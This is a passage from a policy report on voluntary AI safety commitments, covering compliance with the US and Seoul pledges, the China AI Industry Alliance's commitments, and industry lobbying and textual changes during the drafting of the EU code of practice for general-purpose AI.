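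The wording of the commitments made grading difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%). Companies earned about half of the points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, which makes the initial agreement only moderate. One indicator was whether a company protects children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A regulator trying to enforce this promise would have the same difficulty judging compliance.

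The Forum's six members took the top six places. The table separates the founders from the later members, using the companies' individual scores.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of the Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 78.3% |
| Joined in May 2024 | Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| Non-members | The ten other signatories | 40.7% |

The gap between members and non-members is almost 34 percentage points, but it does not show that the Forum improved its members' behaviour. The Forum selects companies that build frontier models, publish safety guidelines and support safety research, and companies earn points in the study for much the same things. Several of the non-members mainly build products on other companies' models and have less to disclose. Membership itself also helped companies earn the indicator on sharing information about risks, though this is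 worth only 3.3 points.

Membership is also hard to separate from early signing. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 later belonged to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. The Forum may have helped the six improve their scores, or the companies that cared most about safety, or about appearing to, may have both signed early and joined. A better test would compare Amazon's and Meta's scores before and after they joined in May 2024, but the study graded each company only once.

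Journalists found similar gaps before this study. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress in 2024, it found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was also critical, but several people told Transformer that the pledges were a good first step because they were quicker than legislation and let officials see how a policy might work before requiring it.

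The record on the Seoul commitments is less detailed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described compliance as "patchy" worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

### The Chinese alliance's commitments

Most Chinese developers made their safety promises through a domestic body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. It is closer to the government than a Western trade association is. China's industry ministry guides it, and CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, provides its secretariat. CAICT drafted safety commitments and published them through the alliance in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek.

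The China AI Industry Alliance's commitments have six parts: safety teams and risk management, testing before release, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research on frontier risks. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired them, because the wording is similar and sometimes identical. The table compares the two texts, using the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

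| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, 20 by September 2025 | 17 at first, 22 by July 2025 |
| Limits on risk | Company sets thresholds for intolerable risk | Company sets "realistic" baselines |
| If the risk remains too high | No development or deployment | No specific promise |
| Openly released models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
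| Public evidence | Company publishes a safety framework | Company discloses its safety measures |

The main difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to stop. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to support economic growth and was wary of looking too restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text is more specific about data and infrastructure security, and it covers openly released models, where companies such as DeepSeek are especially competitive.

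In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, the recommendations formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the newer commitments may therefore be seeing future law early, and has good reason to stay involved while the wording can still change.

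CAICT has followed up more systematically than the White House or the Seoul organisers. In March 2025 it began collecting evidence of what companies had done, and by July, 18 of the 22 signatories had disclosed their practices on a public website. The site summarised 43 practices, such as ways of organising a safety team or responding to an emergency. But *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies. Like early Responsible Care, CAICT got most signatories to report, but it gave outsiders little they could check.

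CAICT also released an expanded version of the commitments in July 2025. The new version added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. It dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots, and did not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent. DeepSeek's absence from this second round may mean very little, because the text reposted by Secrss describes the new version as an initiative by members of a network of research institutions, not a fresh pledge by companies. Elmgren and colleagues, however, counted the absence as a bad sign.

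Independent testing of what companies disclose is still missing. CAICT named it as a next step in July 2025 and still described it as future work in January 2026. CAICT already has much of what it would need. According to the newsletter ChinAI, it has run a safety benchmark since 2024 and relies on the alliance to get companies to take part. An association backed by a ministry should find it easier than the Frontier Model Forum would to persuade members to accept such tests.

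The tests might still focus on different dangers than the Seoul commitments do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of a Shanghai AI conference that July, reported that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. Regulators mainly cared whether AI-generated content was politically acceptable, and paid less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The alliance's benchmark at first covered content, data security and ethics, and CAICT added a category for frontier risks only in 2025.

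## Drafting the EU code for general-purpose AI: who took part and who had access

The American government obtained its 2023 pledges by dealing directly with the companies that would sign them. The EU opened the drafting of its code to companies, associations, campaigners and academics, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September 2024. Developers of general-purpose models also met separately with the experts who wrote the text, but associations did not, so they had to find other ways to influence the code.

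### Why the AI Act relied on a code

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information about their models to companies that build on them, with exceptions for many openly released models. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate and secure it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited people to help draft the code, says the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But the Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk may remain after the developer has reduced it.

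A practical reason for leaving this to a code was that methods for testing models change quickly and few technical standards existed. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expect formal European standards to supplement the code in a few years.

The other reason was political. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that the EU institutions severely weakened most of the binding duties planned for these models during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and left important safeguards to the code. Some of the negotiators' arguments over the law therefore returned during the drafting.

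Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the code should at least cover all the duties above and have clear objectives, with performance indicators "as appropriate". The AI Office and the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, had to judge whether the finished text was adequate, and they published their assessment on 1 August 2025. The Commission could then have approved the code for the whole EU, unless a committee of national experts blocked it by a qualified majority. Governments therefore had two chances to affect the outcome, which made them worth lobbying.

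The July 2026 amendment reduced the governments' role. The Commission now assesses a code itself, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The Act let the Commission decide whether to impose common rules if the code failed, but the AI Office wrote at one point in its call that the Commission "will provide" them. Developers had less to fear from the code failing if the Commission might then do nothing.

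### How the experts drafted the text

Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, answered a letter from concerned lawmakers by promising an open call for participants, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*. The call opened on 30 July 2024 and gave applicants less than four weeks to apply.

To take part, developers and industry associations needed existing or planned operations in the EU, and associations also had to show that the code would affect their members or activities. Civil society groups and organisations of copyright holders had to be present in the EU already and represent the people the code would affect. The European AI Office encouraged individual copyright holders to work through such an organisation. Academics took part as individuals and could live anywhere.

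The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They received no pay and had to declare their interests. They led four working groups, which dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce those risks, and companies' internal risk management.

The first draft drew on a public consultation that received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts published that draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, the working groups met online and participants could comment in writing, normally within two weeks. The final text, with 40 measures, followed in July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

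Marcelin and Apraxine put the number of participants in the first round of drafting at nearly 1,400, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations. According to CCIA's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), model developers made up only 5% of participants. Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers.

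These proportions matter less than they would in a parliament, because the procedure included no vote on the text. The chairs had to combine the comments into a draft, and a participant with a good technical argument, or one whose signature the Commission badly wanted, could have more influence than many others combined.

Participation also seems to have declined over time. The researcher Mateus Carvalho requested the Commission's drafting records through AsktheEU, a website for such requests, and the correspondence gives approximate numbers of feedback forms. Responses to the general form fell from 229 for the second draft to 158 for the third, and responses to the separate form on risk assessment fell from 150 to 107, a drop of about 30% in each case. Some participants may have had nothing to add, but the third draft also arrived nearly a month late and without notice, according to Corporate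 Europe Observatory, and many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process. An association with several policy staff could cope with such a delay more easily.

### Separate workshops for developers

The AI Office invited developers to workshops with the chairs in every round of drafting, in addition to the working groups. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs asked questions based partly on the developers' consultation responses. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) states that the discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send summary minutes to everyone taking part in the drafting.

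The table shows the main channels, with examples where they are known.

| Channel | Model developers | Industry associations | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working groups and written comments | Open | Open | Open |
| Separate workshops with the chairs | Every round | Not invited | One, after the third draft |
| Direct approaches to the Commission | Google's meeting in January 2025 | Joint statement in May 2025 | Open letter to the technology commissioner |
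| Papers sent to national governments | Google and Microsoft | BusinessEurope, an employers' federation | None reported |

Associations could still help members prepare for the workshops, and they could use the other channels when the formal procedure gave them no way to contribute. For example, EuroISPA and nine other associations addressed their May 2025 statement to "EU policymakers" while the chairs were writing the final version in private. The deadline for comments on the last public draft had passed at the end of March. The associations also asked for a similarly flexible approach to the Commission's accompanying guidelines and its template for describing training data.

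Industry could also try to reach the chairs through national governments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page shows that members of the AI Board met the chairs in the week of 20 January 2025, the same week as a developers' workshop. Google and Microsoft sent governments confidential papers, and BusinessEurope sent one to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI. Germany's public lobby register contains another paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which does not name its author. It warns of burdens for car makers, chemical companies, banks and insurers that adapt AI models. A national ministry would probably care more about those industries than about a few American developers. This fits Bouwen's finding that governments want information about their own country's industry.

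### CCIA's report and roundtable

CCIA Europe also tried to influence how the Commission ran the drafting. It commissioned a report from two lawyers, *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), which made ten recommendations. Five concerned the code's aims and content, such as giving developers a reason to sign and following international approaches. The other five concerned the drafting. Padova and Thess wanted the AI Office to stay involved, set clear milestones, and give developers a different role from other participants. They also wanted developers to help decide how detailed each requirement should be.

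They mainly argued that only a few companies build these models, so those companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. And because signing is voluntary, an unattractive procedure could lead developers to rely on their own compliance methods instead.

Padova and Thess cite the EU's privacy codes as a warning. Six years after the GDPR entered into force, regulators had approved only two codes covering several countries and six national ones. Some legal scholars attribute the low number to a slow and expensive procedure. This record is a good reason to draft quickly, but it does not show that developers' views should take priority. Padova and Thess also cite the EU's disinformation code as a success, although the Commission's reviewers could not tell whether it had reduced disinformation.

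On 16 October 2024, a week before the first developers' workshop, CCIA Europe held a roundtable on the drafting. Leading AI companies attended, including some non-members of CCIA, along with academics, civil society and people from governments and the EU institutions. Padova told them that developers' expertise "must take priority". An association hosting such an event can choose the speakers and the questions, which a participant in a working group could not.

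Padova also argued that admitting so many other groups risked contradicting the Act, because Article 56 gives them only a supporting role. But the article does not require the AI Office to give developers priority, or even to invite them.

CCIA's report probably did not lead to the separate workshops, because it is dated August 2024 and the AI Office had already announced the workshops in its call of 30 July. CCIA may have raised the idea earlier, but it could use the report and its roundtable only to defend or extend an advantage that developers already had.

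### The April 2025 investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, published their investigation in April 2025, before the experts finished the code. They interviewed people involved in the drafting and obtained confidential lobbying papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to greatly weaken the code.

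Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half of all invitees. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI also took part. About 350 other organisations, including small businesses and other European companies, had no access to these workshops.

Everyone else had much less opportunity to speak in the working group meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and others voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though some people told the investigators that officials avoided controversial ones. A representative of ARTICLE 19 said participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, and could only react with emojis.

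Outsiders also had difficulty finding allies. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards. Associations had less need to do this, because they already knew their members and had worked with each other on earlier laws. Klüver found that lobbying success depends heavily on coalitions, so the missing list may have put outsiders at a disadvantage.

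Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied the main charge, saying that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own pages, which describe the workshops as an extra channel for developers. The Commission could more plausibly have argued that the advantage was public and was justified because developers would have to carry out the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the procedure could be seen as a compromise. The Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society, but the office did so while giving developers direct access to the chairs.

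The investigators' sources said they never received the promised minutes, which would have allowed other participants to check what developers had told the chairs. Carvalho's later correspondence refers to five sets of workshop minutes, so officials seem to have written some. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, and he replied that this was too few for his research.

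### Access to the final text

Developers may have had their greatest advantage in the last weeks, after the public rounds had ended. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and received exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati works on AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit. Their article argues for a strict code, so it is not a neutral account.

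Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act made a similar complaint in July. They wrote in a letter, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, that most developers had "reportedly" seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on significant changes. They objected to the late removal of public transparency measures and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks.

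Access late in the drafting is valuable because the Commission does not think it can correct individual passages once the experts have finished. If it is right, anyone who first sees a passage on publication is too late to change it. One member of the European Parliament complained that the code excuses some developers from keeping records of energy use that the AI Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify this position.

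### The complaint about consultants

The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help the AI Office with the drafting. People who dealt with the three organisations told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisations prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments before these went into the drafting.

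All three had links to developers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Accenture, which sells services based on several developers' AI models, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

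In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudswoman about Wavestone and Intellera, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. EU contracting rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its work. The complainants also claimed that the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

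They had a precedent in the previous Ombudsman's 2020 criticism of the Commission for hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that the Ombudsman found the Commission had not checked carefully enough for conflicts of interest.

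The AI consultants' role was more limited, because the independent experts wrote the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could still be a political problem. The main risk was that the summaries could make an objection look stronger or weaker than it was, and the chairs may have relied on them because they had hundreds of comments to read in a few weeks. The investigators found no example of such distortion.

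The Ombudswoman has not announced a finding on the complaint. In 2026 she described three open inquiries about AI, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

### Whether access produced influence

The investigation's best evidence of influence is a change that Google and Microsoft had requested in identical words. They wanted large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or used a common source, possibly an association's paper. But the workshops were only one of several ways the request could have reached the chairs. The two papers containing it came from the companies' lobbying of national governments, and that lobbying did not depend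 on workshop access.

The chairs may also have responded to political pressure. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google publicly criticised the code, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The third draft came out a month later. If her promise influenced the chairs, the companies' public criticism may have achieved more than their private discussions. The American government was also attacking EU technology rules at the time, but Bloomberg reported its letter about the code only in late April, too late to explain the third draft.

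Developers would also have had an advantage without any workshops, because they could refuse to sign the code. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without developers' signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". A chair who thought this way would take a developer's written comment more seriously than anyone else's, even if every group had the same number of meetings.

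Organisations outside the developers' workshops could sometimes influence the code. The European policy committee of the ACM, a professional society for computing, submitted advice at the Commission's invitation. It later announced in *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code had incorporated several of its recommendations. However, the chairs may have planned the same measures anyway.

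The evidence for unequal access is strong, but the evidence that the workshops weakened the code is much less certain. Minutes showing that a chair accepted an argument developers had made only in the workshops would be much stronger evidence. The workshops may also have made some requirements more effective, for example if an engineer explained that a proposed test would not detect the danger it was meant to find.

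Individual companies had most of the documented privileges. They spoke to the chairs directly, and some reportedly saw the final draft. This fits Bouwen's prediction that companies would have the best access to the Commission, although his own interviews suggested that associations did. The Commission needed signatures for the code, which only the companies could give.

Associations were more useful for widening the opposition. The ten that signed the May statement could claim to represent firms throughout the AI industry, including many that weren't invited to workshops. Their work also helped developers that were already taking part, since a chair might have taken an objection from Google more seriously after seeing it in a statement from Danish and Swedish business federations.

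### Companies as subjects and partners of regulation

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) looks for corporate influence in the language of the code. It compares the final code with the AI Act and the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019. Oleart and Flores Moleón studied each document's "sociotechnical imaginary", meaning the future it treats as desirable and the part technology should play in it. They classified passages on eight points, including who is responsible for governing AI, which risks matter, and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution.

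Oleart and Flores Moleón found that the 2019 guidelines gave citizens and civil society a role and covered social and environmental effects. The code deals almost entirely with technical risks, which developers manage through tests, reports and documentation. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that large technology companies are both subject to regulation and partners in carrying it out. Under the code, companies write their own safety frameworks and set the criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable, while the AI Office supervises them.

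In product regulation, manufacturers usually test their own products and keep the records, and these duties cost them money without giving them much power. The risk criteria support the argument better, because a company that decides how much risk is acceptable has some control over the standard it must meet. The Seoul commitments gave companies the same freedom, but with no regulator to question their choices.

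The study cannot show how the companies gained this role. Oleart and Flores Moleón refer to privileged access in their conclusion, but they analysed finished texts, not meetings, drafts or lobbying papers. The chairs could have chosen similar wording without the companies' influence, since the AI Act already makes developers responsible for assessing their models' risks.

The comparison with the 2019 guidelines also makes it harder to link access to content. By SOMO's count, the technology industry held most of the seats in the group that wrote those guidelines, while independent experts wrote the code. Yet Oleart and Flores Moleón consider the code more industry-oriented. Companies may have had less reason to resist broad language in the guidelines, which had no legal consequences, than in the code, which helps a regulator judge whether they comply with the law.

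Developers know things about their unreleased models, costs and security that outside experts can't find out for themselves. This partly supports the defence Padova and Thess would give of the companies' role, that nobody else understands the models well enough. It is a reason to ask developers detailed questions, but it doesn't justify keeping their answers from other participants. The AI Office could have published the technical arguments from each workshop, without trade secrets or names, and given independent researchers time to reply before the next draft.

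## What associations asked for and what changed between drafts

Readers can follow much of the argument over the EU code even without the minutes of the developers' workshops, because the drafts include notes in which the experts explain many of their changes and identify whose comments they were answering. These notes appear in both Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025).

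### Broad letters and detailed papers

The associations' papers ranged from general appeals to long lists of objections. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, national digital associations, including those of France, Spain and the Netherlands, called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and asked for lighter reporting. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports twelve signatories, while the copy of the letter on the Czech industry confederation's website lists fifteen. Only one of the letter's requests is specific enough to guide a drafter. It asks for clearer rules on companies that fine-tune another developer's model, or adapt it with further training.

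The European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, made four requests in a paper of 27 February 2025. According to Stieffatre's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the alliance wanted the code to apply only to developers of general-purpose models and to require "appropriate" transparency. It also wanted external assessments only in appropriate cases and no duty to take part in standard-setting organisations.

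eco's *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is much more detailed. eco, a German association with about 1,000 internet companies as members, went through the draft and objected to particular deadlines, definitions, tests and copyright measures.

The most precise paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, probably came from a company. It is in Germany's public lobby register and proposes replacement wording for individual clauses. For example, developers would report the size of their training data in ranges, not exact numbers. The paper has no named author, but its filing number contains the date 8 April 2025. Microsoft's German subsidiary updated its register entry that day, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), so Microsoft is the likely author. The paper is more precise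 than the digital associations' letter, which fits Bouwen's account that companies supply technical detail and associations supply a view of the whole sector.

### The threat not to sign

CCIA Europe issued its warning about developers' adherence the same day the second draft appeared. It objected to mandatory third-party assessment, different treatment for smaller and larger developers, and "far-reaching copyright measures". The ten associations behind the May 2025 statement also warned, in the text EuroISPA published, that low participation would undermine "the very purpose of a Code of Practice".

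Such warnings make a burden on an association's members a problem for the Commission too. Doubts about who would sign seem to have affected at least the timetable. The experts had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025 but published it on 11 March, and Stieffatre attributes the delay partly to these doubts. However, Meta and Google publicly criticised the code that February, so the Commission could learn from the companies themselves that they might refuse to sign.

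In their papers on the third draft, eco and the national digital associations appealed to Europe's competitiveness and the Commission's promise to simplify its rules, rather than threatening that their members would refuse to sign. Most of those members probably build on other companies' models, and an association can't credibly threaten that such companies will refuse to sign a code for model developers.

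The threat not to sign is also imprecise, because a company signs or refuses a whole chapter. When CCIA Europe listed three measures it objected to, the experts could not tell which, if any, would keep a developer from signing. The final code kept external evaluation and copyright duties, and Google, a CCIA member, still signed.

After publication, the associations shifted their focus to the decision to sign. CCIA Europe called the final code a "disproportionate burden" and asked for more time. BSA (2025) was friendlier, reporting that the experts had "partially addressed" some of its concerns, but it also wanted companies to have longer to decide.

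### How the wording changed

The table follows six disputes through the last two drafts and the final code. Copyright has two rows because its measures moved in opposite directions. The first four rows apply only to developers of models with systemic risk, and their final column summarises Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A model report describes how a developer applied its safety framework to a particular model.

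| Point | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Required if the model may add new risks or the developer lacks expertise | Required for all identified risks, unless the model is as safe as one already on the market | Required, unless the model is similarly safe or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, plus a search for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
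| Reports to the AI Office | Model report by release; framework checks every six months | Model report by release; yearly framework checks and a check for each new model | Model report by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report; no separate check for each model |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The same documents or summaries, but only where necessary to assess and reduce risks | Summaries, only where necessary to assess or reduce risks |
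| Training data from third parties | Seek assurances about copyright, or check samples | Try to find out whether the collector respected websites' opt-outs | No specific duty |
| Output that infringes copyright | Best efforts to prevent the model from reproducing works | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Technical safeguards to prevent infringement |
| Smaller companies | Exempt from several copyright requirements | Few exemptions; may agree alternatives with the AI Office on some tests | May ask the AI Office for support; no general exemption |

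### Demands from the other side

Several groups wanted a stricter text. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected mainly to the treatment of fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups, made a similar complaint and warned that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

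Seven members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in March 2025. All seven had led work on the AI Act for the Parliament or their political groups, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and urged her to reject the code if necessary.

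The conflict over copyright was partly between two industries, because copyright holders also had associations lobbying for them. The Börsenverein (2025), which represents German publishers and booksellers, argued that the third draft settled open legal questions in ways that disadvantaged authors. It wanted the code to name those questions openly, and warned that otherwise a developer could follow the code and still be sued by an author. The European Writers' Council (2025) criticised the procedure as flawed and too favourable to the AI industry.

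The next table adds each side's demands and a rough score for preference attainment, which compares what a group wanted with what it got. On each point, 0 is the associations' request and 100 is the strictest demand from the other side. The positions are approximate judgments in steps of 25. The score is the second draft's position minus the final code's, so a positive score means the text moved towards the associations.

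| Point | Associations wanted | Opponents wanted | Second draft | Final code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | eco: voluntary | CDT: compulsory, with a wider scope | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Compulsory risks | eco: narrower definitions | CDT: include fundamental rights | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| Reports to the AI Office | EuroISPA and nine others: simpler rules | Some participants: longer records of incidents | 75 | 50 | +25 |
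| Publication | CCIA Europe: protect trade secrets | CDT: publish by default | 75 | 25 | +50 |
| Third-party data | EuroISPA and nine others: nothing beyond the Act | Börsenverein: do not decide open questions against authors | 75 | 0 | +75 |
| Infringing output | eco: remove the duty | Börsenverein: as above | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Smaller companies | CCIA Europe: no special treatment; eco: easier requirements | None found | – | – | – |

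The six scores average about +21, a modest movement towards the associations. But this average weights external evaluation and third-party data equally, although they may matter very differently for safety. Dür and colleagues measured success against the outcome if there is no agreement. This report uses the second draft as the baseline instead, because nobody knows what common rules the Commission would have written if the code had failed.

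### External evaluation survived

The associations had a good legal argument against compulsory external evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but its preamble mentions both internal and external testing. eco and the paper probably written by Microsoft relied on this passage. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers agreed that the third draft went beyond the Act. He argued that a code may clarify the law's duties but cannot add new ones, however reasonable.

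The requirement for independent testing stayed in every draft. The first version, as quoted by The Decoder, required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Developers told the experts drafting the code that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the rule could turn into an approval system. Other participants wanted strict compulsory testing.

The experts looked for a compromise in the second draft. Developers would need outside evaluators only if they could not show that a model added no risk beyond those of models already on the market, or if they lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. Developers could also reject the evaluators' recommendations if they recorded the disagreement. This requirement was narrower than the one in the first draft, but CCIA Europe complained that the second draft had "resurrected" an idea legislators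 had dismissed.

In the third draft, the experts extended the requirement to every systemic risk that a developer had identified. They also gave developers until November 2025 to find evaluators and let them turn down anyone who refused to protect confidential information. A developer that found nobody suitable could go ahead, but had to count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

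The final code keeps two exemptions, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. Developers can usually make this comparison only with their own models, because they lack enough information about others, so the exemption should mainly help with new versions of models they have already assessed. The other exemption applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It could become a large loophole if evaluators remain scarce, but it would shrink as more enter the market.

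The score for this row depends heavily on which draft is the starting point. The associations lost 25 points relative to the second draft but gained 25 relative to the first, which had no such exemptions in the quoted passage and would score about 100. Both descriptions are accurate, so an association could use whichever suited its audience.

### Fundamental rights came partly back

The second draft listed five risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list, as Google and Microsoft had asked. A developer had to assess a risk on that list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

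CDT argued that the new condition could let a developer conclude that it never had to examine discrimination, because simpler models discriminate too. CDT thought scale should also count, because thousands of products may be built on one model and share its bias. It also disputed the premise that discrimination is unrelated to a model's capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but became more prejudiced against its speakers.

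The experts argued in their defence that other laws covered these risks better. CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many developers run neither.

In the final code, the experts did not return discrimination to the compulsory list but required a broader search for risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Bitkom (2025), Germany's main digital association, criticised this as a "tightened" duty to look continuously for any risk a model might cause. Its criticism is the best evidence that the change was real. Bitkom said methods for identifying and assessing risks to rights and society hardly existed, which would leave developers uncertain about what the law required.

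The members of the European Parliament may be partly responsible for the change. They had negotiated the Act, so they could say with authority what it was supposed to cover, and they gave the Commission a political reason to worry about a weak text as well as a strict one. But CDT and others had made the same demand, and the experts may have reconsidered without any pressure.

The associations and the probable Microsoft paper also failed to narrow the list further, and harmful manipulation stayed compulsory. The paper asked for it to become optional because it depends mostly on how a company builds a product around a model. eco asked for a more precise definition and for the makers of such products to bear more of the responsibility.

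### Reporting and publication became lighter

Industry got more of what it wanted on paperwork. Developers had worried that sending the AI Office a model report before release would amount to asking for permission, so the experts made the report due at release. The experts also dropped a regular check of whether developers were following their own frameworks, after "many stakeholders, in particular providers" complained that the check created paperwork without reducing risk.

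Some changes to reporting went against industry. The third draft set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also extended the period for which developers had to keep incident records from 12 to 36 months, because participants had found 12 months too short.

The third draft required a separate check for each new model, due about four weeks after the developer notified the AI Office of the model. The paper probably written by Microsoft objected that training would often still be under way, so the check would give a misleading picture of the finished model. eco also questioned why developers had to submit an assessment before they had completed the model. The final code left this check out. The request was reasonable, and both a company and an association made it, so its success is little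 evidence of which was more persuasive.

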